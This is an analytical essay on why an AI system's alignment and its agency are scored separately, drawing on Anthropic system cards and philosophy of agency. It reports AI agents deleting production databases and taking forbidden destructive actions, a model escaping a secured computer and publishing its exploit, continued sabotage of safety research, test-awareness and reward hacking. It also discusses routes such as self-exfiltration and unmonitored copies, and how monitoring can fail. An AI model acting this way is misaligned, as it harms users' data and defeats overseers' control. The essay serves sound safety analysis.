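# Degree of alignment and degree of agency in judgments about AI

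## What alignment and agency each measure

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial systems aim at, and do, what people want from them. Researchers and developers usually treat success as a matter of degree, calling one model "mostly aligned" and another better aligned than its predecessor. Such judgments can conflate how well a system's aims and conduct fit what people want with how much of an agent the system is, meaning how far it pursues goals by its own choice of actions. People might call both a thermostat and a program that runs a factory "mostly aligned", but the phrase may not mean the same thing in both cases.

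Suppose that a spam filter and a server agent both behave acceptably 98% of the time. The filter sorts 200 messages a day and puts four in the wrong folder. Each mistake affects only one message and doesn't change how the filter handles the next. The server agent is a language model with access to a company's machines. It reads logs, writes and runs commands, and uses the results to choose the next command. For the agent, it matters a good deal whether the 98% refers to single commands or whole jobs. If it refers to commands, a job takes fifty of them, and errors are independent, then the chance of completing a job without a bad command is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36%. If it refers to jobs, then one job in fifty goes wrong, and a mislabelled log file counts the same as an erased database.

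In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public log of AI incidents, reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. An agent could do this once and still have a success rate of 98%, or even 99.9%.

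### Five things to keep apart

Alignment is the fit between what a system aims at or does and what the people it should serve want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, defines it as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Those may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, so someone must decide whose wishes count before anyone can score the fit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists and officials in May 2026, instead uses the word for the activity of creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. Its glossary adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. That is a limitation, because a system can behave as intended while pursuing a different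 goal, as long as that goal and the intended one lead to the same actions.

Fortune (2025) reports a plain case of bad fit. According to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, during a freeze on all changes, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live company database containing data on more than 1,200 executives. Nobody wanted the deletion, and it violated a standing instruction.

Capability is what a system can do if it tries, regardless of what it actually tries to do. A model that could write working malware has that capability even if it declines every request for it.

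Agency is the extent to which a system pursues goals by choosing its own actions, across situations and over time. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat it as a profile of seven capacities, each a matter of degree, including representing the environment, planning, learning from feedback and acting without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost no agency, since it only triggers a fixed response. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and starts itself when dust builds up has a little more, enough in their view to have some claim to being an agent. They note that people do not usually count image classifiers as agents, because these programs only predict and categorise. A spam filter is similar, but it moves mail as well as labelling it.

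Autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction or approval. It is one component of agency, but it can be high when the other components are low, and vice versa. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) give two examples in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision. An agent with many tools has higher agency, but it has lower autonomy if it stops to ask its user for feedback. They define agency more narrowly, as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, so they treat autonomy as separate from agency rather than as part of it. They argue that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can require even a very capable agent to consult the user before every action.

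People often hand over some kinds of decision to AI and keep others. Anthropic used a classifier to judge whether the user or the model made each meaningful decision in sessions with its coding agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run, including commands that delete a database.

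Stakes are how much can be lost through a system's decisions before anyone can correct them. They depend on the system's surroundings at least as much as on the system. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed the setup more than the model. The hosting company's interface let a single call wipe a storage volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the agent's access token also worked outside the test environment. If the backups had been stored elsewhere, the same bad decision by the same agent could have done much less damage.

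### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) makes the best-known argument for separating a system's goals from its abilities. Its orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. Since a search for good plans can serve any goal, a very intelligent machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

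One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent system would learn what is good and be motivated by that knowledge. Bostrom replies that a system might be excellent at means-end reasoning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to fully understand moral facts. The thesis could therefore be true even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them.

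If intelligence leaves a system's final goal open, as Bostrom's thesis holds, it also leaves open whether that goal fits what people want, so alignment has to be measured separately from intelligence. This only partly supports separate scales for alignment and agency. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense is closer to capability than to agency: a brilliant planner that only answers questions is very intelligent but not very agentic. The thesis also concerns which combinations are possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not make it practically easy to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal. Alignment and agency could still be correlated, as height and weight are, even though people of almost any height can have a wide range of weights. Logic alone cannot determine whether training makes more agentic models more or less aligned. Models that are better at long tasks might also read instructions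 better, or training for results might teach them to cut corners.

Bostrom also concedes exceptions at the low end of the intelligence scale. A very unintelligent system may not have the memory to hold complex motivations. And for a system to have a goal at all, the goal may need to be integrated with the processes that produce its decisions. These qualifications are minor for a superintelligence but central for a simple system like a spam filter.

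### Four components of agency

A single scale of agency omits nearly as much information as a single success rate. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) splits agency into four components and grades each from 0 to 5.

Autonomy (A) runs from total dependence on a human principal to acting with no oversight or control. Efficacy (E) is the ability to perceive an environment and change it, and its grade depends on both how much the agent can change and how consequential the environment is. An agent gets E.3 if it has a small repertoire in the physical world, or a wider one but can reach the world only through human intermediaries. Goal complexity (GC) starts with pursuing one simple goal directly. By level 4 an agent balances and sequences many subgoals, and at level 5 it generates its own goals. Generality (G) is the range of tasks and domains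 in which the agent works, from a single game to everything human minds do.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then profile four systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; a Waymo driverless car; ChatGPT-3.5 as a plain chatbot; and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as browser control. All four are old by the standards of late 2026, but the comparison does not require current systems.

| Component | AlphaGo | Waymo car | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
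|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.4 | A.2 | A.3 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.4 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.4 | GC.3 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.2 | G.3 | G.3 |

Although AlphaGo has completely mastered Go, it has the lowest grade on three of the four components. It equals Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomy, and the large difference between them is that AlphaGo's moves change only the Go board. The Waymo car ranks higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy, ties with it on goal complexity, and ranks lower on generality. Whether the car or Claude is more of an agent depends on how much weight each component gets. Adding up the grades would not settle this, because they are ranks.

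A profile also depends on how the model is deployed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that tools, memory or a new setting can change a system's grades even if the underlying model stays the same.

Some of the scheme's dimensions seem to overlap with stakes and capability. Efficacy includes how much the environment matters to human life, which is a large part of what stakes are. If efficacy counts as agency, a finding that more agency means more harm from mistakes is partly true by definition. Goal complexity measures the goals that an agent can handle, which sounds a lot like capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and tests, makes a similar point about autonomy, noting that most evaluations of it, including Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, rely on capability benchmarks. Formal measures of goal-directedness are one attempt to reduce this overlap.

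### Four systems on a grid

A rough grid is useful despite those reservations. It sorts particular systems doing particular things, and it reduces the continuous scales of alignment and agency to high and low.

| | Good alignment | Poor alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Low agency** | A spam filter whose few errors land where the user can find them | MCAS, the automatic trim system on the Boeing 737 MAX |
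| **High agency** | A Waymo car on a trip that ends where the passenger asked, within the traffic rules | The coding agent that wiped PocketOS's data |

*Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (Tallam, 2025) describes MCAS as a static set of rules. MCAS read one sensor, and when that sensor reported too steep a climb, it pushed the aircraft's nose down, repeatedly if the reading persisted. Faulty readings led to two fatal crashes. Judged by its conduct, MCAS fit very poorly with what pilots and passengers wanted, yet it had almost no agency, so low agency does not guarantee low stakes. Many engineers would call the design defective rather than "misaligned".

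The PocketOS agent's misreading of a routine task could likewise have been a failure of alignment or only of competence. According to TechSpot, the agent later said it had guessed instead of verifying and had run a destructive command that no one requested. If so, it could have checked but did not, which points to alignment. But a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause.

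### Three roles for agency in the verdict

People's judgments of an AI system seem to shift with its agency. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave about 160 participants a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. In the low-agency version, the user tells the system to make money by hacking. In the medium-agency version, the user asks only for money and the system chooses the method. In the high-agency version, the system also chooses the goal. On a scale from 0 to 100, mean blame for the AI was 47, 74 and 73 in the low, medium and high versions, while mean blame for the user was 87, 50 and 49.

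The stories vary the system's alignment with its user as well as its agency. In the low-agency version the system does exactly what its user wants, and in the medium-agency version it presumably does not. Blame jumps between these two versions, but because alignment also falls, the jump may not be due to agency alone. The step from medium to high agency is the cleaner test of agency, and blame stays flat there.

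In judgments about alignment, as opposed to blame, agency might be a precondition. On this view, a system with too little agency has no aims that could fit or fail to fit anyone's wishes, so calling it aligned is a figure of speech. Bostrom's caveat about goals and decision processes gives this view some support. The filter's 98% would then be an accuracy rate, and the filter would be neither aligned nor misaligned.

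Agency might instead be a multiplier. The verdict would still apply to every system, but the same degree of misfit would do more harm in a system that acts more widely, for longer and with fewer checks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel lean toward this view when they tie efficacy to the level of risk. A score of 98% could then be fine for the filter and unacceptable for the server agent. But agency cannot be the only multiplier, because high stakes were enough to make MCAS, a very simple system, deadly.

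The remaining possibility is that alignment is only a matter of fit and agency has no role in it. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is at least compatible with this view, since it refers to capabilities and intentions but not to agency. The filter and the server agent would then get the same alignment score if they had the same fit. Their differences would still matter when a company decides what permissions to grant, but they would be differences in risk rather than alignment.

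A person can combine the precondition and multiplier views by holding that the verdict requires some minimum of agency and that, above this minimum, more agency makes a given misfit worse. Both views are incompatible with the view that agency has no role.

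## The case for scoring alignment and agency separately

If the same misfit does more harm in a system that acts more widely, a developer could improve a model's alignment and still end up with a more dangerous model. Anthropic reported this combination in April 2026 in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model with unusually strong hacking skills. The *System Card* rates the model as the company's best-aligned release to date by a significant margin, but also as the release that likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk. Largely because of the hacking skills, Anthropic held the model back from general release and offered it to selected partners for defensive security work.

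A single scale from "badly aligned" to "well aligned" can't represent both findings. Placing the model at the top would mean the scale doesn't track danger, while placing it lower would hide a real improvement in how the model behaves.

### The mountaineering guide

Anthropic explains the combination by comparing two mountaineering guides. The novice is more careless but leads easier climbs. The seasoned guide is more careful, but clients hire them for harder climbs, and they have the skill to reach the most remote and dangerous places. The extra scope and skill can more than cancel out the extra caution.

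The company gives three reasons why the same holds for models. A bad action by a more capable model can do more harm, whether it comes from a bad aim or a misread request. Such a model also tends to use complex tools in ways that ordinary users find unintuitive, which makes casual oversight harder. And because it usually works well, users have an incentive to give it more autonomy and wider permissions, and to watch it less. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* correctly states that more capable models can do more harm if they fail, but it leaves out oversight and autonomy.

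Only one of Anthropic's three reasons, the one about autonomy and permissions, is directly about agency. The other two are mostly about capability. The Mythos case therefore shows that alignment needs a separate score from ability, autonomy and access taken together, but it doesn't show how much of the added risk comes from agency alone.

Some of the incidents show how judgments about AI combine alignment with agency. A researcher asked an early version of the model to stop one evaluation that was running on a server. The model stopped all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. A chatbot with no access to the server could have misread the request just as badly and done no damage. In another test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a secured computer and message a researcher. It did both, and then, without being asked, posted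 details of its exploit on several public websites. A weaker model with the same tendency would not have got far enough to reveal it.

### Measured rates of unwanted actions

The evidence for "best-aligned" comes partly from a test of destructive behaviour. The model had to finish a task that was hard to complete without side effects, under time pressure and with no human to consult, while a second AI model simulated the responses of a live computer system. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time and was ineffective in a further 0.5% of cases, for example because it gave up without looking for a safe alternative. The company calls both results a significant improvement over all its previous models.

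Another test used real coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or killing jobs. Anthropic cut each record off just before the destructive step and let both models choose the next action. Mythos Preview took destructive actions less often than Opus 4.6 in both models' sessions, but the size of the gap depended heavily on which model's sessions were used. In broader testing, behaviour related to deception and the success rate of attempts to get the model to help with misuse both fell by more than half relative to Opus 4.6.

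Mythos Preview did worse than other models on some measures of alignment. External testers placed models in the middle of a transcript in which an AI research agent had already begun to sabotage safety research. An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its outputs conflicted with its written reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. It never started such sabotage in the unprompted tests, and Anthropic considers the weakness fairly narrow. The label "best-aligned" summarizes many measures, most but not all of which agree.

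In internal use, Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. It attributes the increase mainly to wider use and, to a lesser extent, to slightly worse behaviour in those versions. The second explanation seems to conflict with the company's statement elsewhere that the early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, though they may have behaved better overall and worse in this one respect. Anthropic also changed the training in response to these incidents and built the destructive-action tests to target the same problem, so the 0.3% is better evidence about known kinds of recklessness than about new ones.

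### Attempt and success

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanied the system card, uses this separation as its method. A model can cause harm through its own misaligned action only if it attempts the action and succeeds. Anthropic assesses the likelihood of an attempt under alignment, and the likelihood of success under monitoring and security. The analysis excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people.

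On the alignment side, the company has moderate confidence that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of the six routes to serious harm it considers. The exception is its concern that the model might take a reckless shortcut with a bad side effect, such as getting around a security barrier and leaving a permanent hole in it. On the agency side, the company expects its monitoring to expose egregious activity on most of the routes. But most of that monitoring reviews records after the event, so it is little use against irreversible actions.

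Anthropic then rates how much each mitigating factor contributes to its confidence. No factor rates higher than moderate.

| Route to harm | Reasons to expect no attempt | Reasons to expect an attempt to fail or do limited damage |
|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, many times over | No sign of the tendency: moderate. Training that rewards good work: weak | Monitoring: weak. Staff check the work anyway: moderate |
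| Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | No sign of the tendency: moderate | Monitoring: moderate. Staff check the work anyway: weak |
| Planting security holes in code for later models to use | No sign of the tendency: moderate | Monitoring: moderate. Other security tools: moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | No sign of the tendency: moderate | Data review and monitoring: weak. Better safeguards in future: weak |
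| Copying a model to an outside server and running it there | No sign of the tendency: moderate | Monitoring: weak. Limited stakes: moderate. Security around the model's files: weak |
| Running an unmonitored copy inside the company | No sign of a tendency to launch one: weak. No sign of a tendency to use it for harm: moderate | Monitoring: weak. Tracking of computer use: weak |

Everything in the right-hand column is weak for corrupted training data and the unmonitored copy, so confidence about those two routes rests mostly on the belief that the model won't try them. But decent defences against planted security holes would remain even if that belief were wrong. A single figure for "alignment risk" would not show which routes become dangerous if the alignment estimate is mistaken.

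Overall, Anthropic judges the risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". It gives no probabilities, so outsiders can't check how the two halves combine. The company concludes that a much more capable model with the same tendencies would probably get a higher risk rating, so keeping risk low requires faster progress on safeguards.

### How a tenfold improvement can double the risk

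Expected loss is the number of harmful attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the loss when one does. Suppose a company replaces an older model with a newer one and gives the new one more access.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts per million jobs | 100 | 10 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 40% |
| Loss from each success | $10,000 | $50,000 |
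| Expected loss per attempt | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss per million jobs | $100,000 | $200,000 |

The attempt rate falls tenfold, but greater ability makes each attempt four times as likely to succeed, and wider access makes each success five times as harmful. The expected harm per attempt therefore rises twentyfold, and the overall risk doubles.

Successful attempts also fall, from ten per million jobs to four. Someone who counted only attempts or successes would report an improvement, even though the damage doubled. To do no more damage than the older model, the newer one could make at most five attempts per million jobs.

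These figures are per job. If the company likes the newer model enough to assign it three times as many jobs, the total expected loss becomes six times what it was with the older model. That additional factor of three comes entirely from the company's choices.

### What Anthropic reported for later models

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two versions of one model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos 5 is for trusted partners. Anthropic found the model somewhat more capable but slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview. General release also added two routes to harm that the earlier analysis had left out: undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments.

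Anthropic nevertheless did not change its overall assessment that the risk was very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. (The executive summary of the same document calls the risk "low".) Anthropic judged the differences too small to raise the risk significantly, and it may well be right. But a category this broad could stay the same through several small changes for the worse, which is a reason to publish the components as well.

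One of the new tests does separate the components. Anthropic again cut off real coding sessions just before a destructive step, but this time let each model take up to eight further actions and had another AI model rate the results. Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to do something destructive, but its destructive actions tended to reach further. For example, it might change a shared database where Mythos Preview might have changed only local code. Anthropic averaged reach over only the runs that contained a destructive action, so the many harmless runs couldn't dilute it. A test that recorded only frequency would have missed the regression. Claude Opus 4.8, the best generally available model before Fable 5, did better on both frequency and reach.

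In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports the strongest overall hacking capabilities of any model it has released. It also cites increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. A score alone also omits this kind of uncertainty. A model whose estimated attempt rate is low but very uncertain may warrant less access than one whose rate is slightly higher but well known to its developer.

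### What a single score loses

Some people will want one number anyway, because whether to release or buy a model is a single decision. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) presents a theoretical design for such a number, without experiments.

The design starts with a capability score. An assessor rates each element that the system's kind of agency requires, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and weights the ratings. The elements include situated perception, standing intentions, a sense of what matters in a given situation, selection of behaviour within constraints, and learning from feedback. The capability score is therefore closer to a measure of agency than of raw ability.

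An aligned score then applies a discount for violations, and a parameter called β sets how strict the discount is. Violations are graded by severity, so interrupting a user at a bad moment can count less than reading messages without permission. These graded penalties apply to soft violations, which the score adds up, so a system can commit a few small ones and still do well overall. The system has to enforce hard constraints at each decision, just as a "shield" in reinforcement learning blocks or replaces a forbidden action before it happens. A high capability score therefore doesn't allow a system to violate a hard constraint.

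That treatment of hard constraints removes the worst trade-offs, but trade-offs involving soft constraints remain. Suppose, for simplicity, that the discount for violations is a percentage of the capability score. An assistant with a capability score of 0.9 and a discount of one third then gets 0.6, the same as a much more limited assistant with a capability score of 0.6 and no violations. The first needs retraining or tighter permissions, while the second may need only better tools, and the combined score doesn't show this difference. A stricter discount would also rank the limited assistant higher, even though neither system had changed.

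Capability also counts in opposite directions in the two approaches. More capability raises a discounted score of this kind if the violations stay the same, but it raises the risk in Anthropic's analysis if the system's tendencies stay the same. Both make sense, because the score measures merit and the analysis estimates danger. But a buyer who used the score to judge danger would give the widest access to a very able system with a modest record of violations, which is roughly the case of the seasoned guide on the hardest climb. Grading violations by severity helps only after a serious one has been recorded.

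The two scores can still be combined at the end, as Anthropic does when it reaches its overall verdict. The separate scores remain useful because retraining mainly affects the attempt rate, while permissions, backups and monitoring mainly affect what an attempt can achieve.

### Whether the two scores are independent

One objection to scoring alignment and agency separately is that they vary together. People give a well-behaved model more freedom, which gives it more chances to fail. Anthropic reports that its staff used Mythos Preview broadly because it seemed unusually reliable, often with wider permissions and less human interaction than they had allowed earlier models. One of Anthropic's better reassurances about deliberately bad research is that people still check Claude's work, but it expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable.

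Whether better alignment reduces risk depends on how much users relax their controls in response. Let *m* be the rate of harmful attempts, and suppose that as *m* falls, users relax their controls so that the expected loss per attempt grows in proportion to 1/*m*ᵏ. Overall risk is then proportional to *m*¹⁻ᵏ. Better alignment reduces risk if *k* is below 1, leaves it unchanged if *k* equals 1 because the looser controls cancel the gain, and increases it if *k* is above 1. The tenfold and twentyfold changes in the invented example correspond to a *k* of about 1.3, if trust alone explained the higher loss per attempt. A company has some control over *k*, because it can require operators to keep checking a model that rarely fails.

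This kind of dependence is a reason to keep two scores. If *k* is 1, a combined risk figure would stay flat as the model improved and supervision slackened, so it would hide both changes.

The objection is stronger against multiplying the two estimates. A rate of attempts measured under close supervision may not hold under loose supervision, because long sessions with wide access can prompt attempts in ways the test did not. Anthropic had this problem with Mythos Preview. It had difficulty imitating long sessions on networked computers in its automated audits, and it admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first deployed them internally.

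Ability can distort the measured attempt rate as well. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and, in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, found signs that the model was considering whether it was in a test. A model that can recognise a test may behave better there than elsewhere. Anthropic also uses evidence about the model's covert abilities to judge both whether it could hide bad aims from auditors and whether it could evade monitors. If the company underestimates those abilities, it will be too optimistic about both attempts and successes.

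An attempt rate therefore means little without the conditions under which it was measured. The 0.3% rate for Mythos Preview comes from simulated tasks with a particular set of tools and pressures. Before giving a model more access because of a good rate, a developer would need to measure the rate again at the new level of access.

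## What "mostly aligned" can mean for a weak agent

Anthropic's attempt rates make sense only for a system that attempts things. A spam filter moves mail between folders, but I doubt that it attempts anything, so its 98% must be a different kind of score.

People who call a system "mostly aligned" could mean that most of its behaviour is acceptable, that its goals are close to the intended ones, or that it behaves well in most kinds of situation. The first meaning gives common situations the most weight, while the third counts a rare kind as much as a common one. Suppose a chat model gives dangerous advice whenever a user mentions one particular drug, which happens in one conversation in 10,000. The model behaves well 99.99% of the time, but badly every time that drug comes up. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the related problem that common interventions on a misaligned model can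 hide the misalignment, so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers.

Goals can also be close to the intended ones without matching them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Thorstad also compares definitions of misalignment. Ngo and Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned if it is unintended and arises from problems with a system's objectives, so even this behavioural definition doesn't apply to a device without objectives.

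### What is aligned, and to what

Alignment is a relation between a thing and a standard, so judging it requires specifying both. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper on the competing meanings of "AI alignment", finds that researchers disagree about both and describes three ideals.

Under Task Reliability, a system is aligned if it does what people want, and misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. Testers can measure its behaviour locally and judge it against what the developers intended. Under Social Judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen undesirable social trends. Judging this involves looking at the setting as well, and the standard comes from outside the company. Under Takeover Avoidance, a system is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in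 the real world. This ideal comes from worries about future systems that are smarter than people and have reason to hide their objectives.

The spam filter clearly does well on Task Reliability, since it put 196 of its 200 messages in the right folder. Judging it on Social Judiciousness might reveal a problem that the 98% doesn't show. If the four errors usually affect people who write in a second language, the filter could be keeping them from getting replies to job applications. There is almost nothing to judge on Takeover Avoidance. The filter doesn't optimize for any effect in the world, so it isn't misaligned, but the same is true of objects with no agency at all.

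Jha and colleagues also contrast harms from misdirected competence with harms from incompetence. Takeover is necessarily a harm of the first kind, while social harms can be of either kind. This can lead to conflicting advice. Training a language model to make fewer false statements reduces the harm from its incompetence, but a researcher who worries about takeover may object that it also makes the model more capable. That worry doesn't apply to a more accurate spam filter, so the two ideals don't conflict there.

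Their other distinction is between positive alignment (having the properties people want) and negative alignment (lacking the properties they don't want). In logic, the two are equivalent if they cover the same acts. In practice, testers check the first on a fixed task and can't list every way to violate the second. They can come close for a thermostat, which only switches a boiler on or off. A good reliability score therefore covers most of what anyone could ask about a thermostat, but leaves most questions unanswered about an agent that can write and run its own commands.

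### From thermostat to utility maximizer

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a spectrum that begins with a thermostat, followed by a thermostat with a better algorithm and then one that also controls the windows. A system much further along takes every well-priced opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, including upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. The far end would be a utility maximizer, which always does whatever scores highest on one fixed ranking of outcomes, given its beliefs.

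No physical system can be a utility maximizer, because the computation is intractable. Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for any machine that pushes toward particular goals without being a utility maximizer, and says that humans are pseudo-agents at best. "Weak pseudo-agents" are even less like maximizers than humans are, but they still make some outcome much more likely.

Grace describes a house-tidying machine made from a huge number of if-then rules. If its body is in the hallway, it moves north; if its hands are by its legs and its body is in the kitchen, it raises its hands to its waist. With enough such rules, it could tidy a house reliably. But it doesn't search for ways to make the house tidy, so Grace would not expect it to find strange new ones or to cope well in unfamiliar circumstances.

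If the machine is given a bad rule, such as putting any paper on the kitchen floor in the bin, it will throw away a letter from the tax office that falls off the table. The share of its behaviour that is acceptable drops a little, as does the share of situations it handles well. But nothing in the machine corresponds to a slightly wrong goal, and the owner can delete the rule without changing how the rest of the machine works.

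By contrast, a machine that ranked outcomes and gave too little weight to paperwork could lose letters in every room, by methods nobody had listed, and blocking one method would leave the others. For such a machine, it helps to ask how close its goal is to the intended one, because a single hypothesis about its ranking predicts errors that nobody has seen yet.

### Whether a thermostat has a goal

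In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) explains goals through prediction. An observer can predict a device's behaviour from its physical make-up (the physical stance), from the assumption that it works as designed (the design stance), or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour.

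Dennett excludes things when describing them as having beliefs and desires adds no predictive power. Without this condition, everything would seem to qualify. A lectern behaves just as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilized world and wanted to stay there, but everyone already knew it would stay put.

The thermostat qualifies, but only as a degenerate case. The same mechanism, connected to other devices, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little about it is specific to heat. Dennett then imagines giving it an eye that detects shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of choosing and buying fuel. With each addition, fewer other jobs would suit its internal organization, until in practice only one interpretation of its states remains.

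The installer determines the simple thermostat's goal by what they connect it to. If the owner wants 70 degrees and the dial is set to 68, the goal is two degrees off, but this describes only the dial setting. The enriched thermostat could have a goal that nobody set, such as saving fuel even when that makes the people in the room uncomfortable, and its owner would have to learn this from its behavior.

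*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many kinds of sensory input. No single mechanical explanation covers exactly that range of behaviour, so describing what the animal wants adds some understanding. One mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so on this test the thermostat has no wants, and no goal that could be close to the intended one.

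In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) starts from Dennett's account and builds on it. A system is minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situations and maintains them against disturbance. A system that doesn't do this isn't an agent. A chess engine meets this condition, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because there is no state it keeps seeking. Dung then grades agents on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and acting for reasons. One system has more agency than another, without qualification, only if it is at least equal on all five and higher on some.

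By these criteria, the spam filter resembles the calculator, even though it is much more sophisticated than the thermostat. It labels incoming messages but doesn't restore the inbox if someone rearranges it. The thermostat does restore the temperature, though only in a narrow range of situations, and it also starts by itself and affects the physical world. In Dung's assessment, a language model without tools lacks both autonomy and efficacy, since it waits for a prompt and produces only text. But the model presumably plans better than the thermostat, so neither of the two has more agency overall.

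| | Most behaviour is acceptable | Goals are close to the intended ones | Good conduct holds in most situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thermostat** | Share of hours near the wanted temperature | At most, the gap between the dial and the wanted temperature | A short list, such as open windows or sun on the sensor |
| **Spam filter** | Share of messages in the right folder | Hardly defined: the nearest thing is the target its developers trained it on | A longer list, such as new languages and new kinds of spam |
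| **Chat model** | Share of acceptable replies, which depends on the sample of conversations | Partly defined: several descriptions of its goal may fit | An open-ended list |
| **Long-running agent** | Share of commands or of jobs, which can differ widely | Defined, and useful for predicting its next steps | An open-ended list, and the agent's own actions create some of the situations |

The entry for the agent's goals is the most controversial. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, one comment attributes harm to human values imprinted in the model, "not because AI has its own goals". Another comment cites a coding agent that dropped a table from a live database. The agent was surely pursuing a subtask on a checklist it had made to achieve a larger human goal, and according to this comment, "That's still an AI goal." Dennett's account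 favours the second view, because someone predicting the agent's next command would learn more from its checklist than from the values of the people who wrote its training data.

### What the 2% consists of

A spam filter can put the same email in the wrong folder because it has the wrong goal or because part of it is broken. On Dennett's account, a system malfunctions when it departs from the behavior we would predict from its design. Most of a spam filter's errors are not malfunctions in this sense, because the program runs as its developers built it.

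Many of a weak agent's failures are probably due to incompetence. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), on the code-writing model Codex, calls a system misaligned if it can do a task that people want done but "chooses" not to. A system that lacks the ability is only incompetent. Codex imitated the kind of text it had learned from, so if a user's code contained subtle mistakes, it might suggest more code that looked good but was wrong, even though it could do better.

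It isn't always obvious whether a system could have done better. *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (Dung, 2023) starts with a rudimentary chess program that loses to mediocre players. The program is trying to win, as its designer wants, so it is weak rather than misaligned. Misalignment is the better explanation if the desired behaviour would have been no harder than the actual behaviour, if less capable systems behave better, or if a small change to the prompt produces the desired behaviour. An agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners meets the first two conditions. It learned to score more points by circling and repeatedly crashing than it could by racing. A less capable agent might not have discovered this strategy and might have tried to finish the race instead.

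*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) instead calls a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. If the system doesn't know that it will cause the harm, it has made a mistake. For example, an agent that runs a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. The paper uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include acting on a learned, "instinctive" bias, so a system can be misaligned without any deliberate plan.

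Consider four errors that a spam filter might make in one day:

- A fraudulent message gets through because it uses a trick unlike anything in the training data.
- A damaged file makes the filter skip a message.
- A friend's message scores just above the cut-off for spam, which the engineers set low to catch more fraud.
- A newsletter that the user reads every week goes to spam because thousands of other subscribers reported it.

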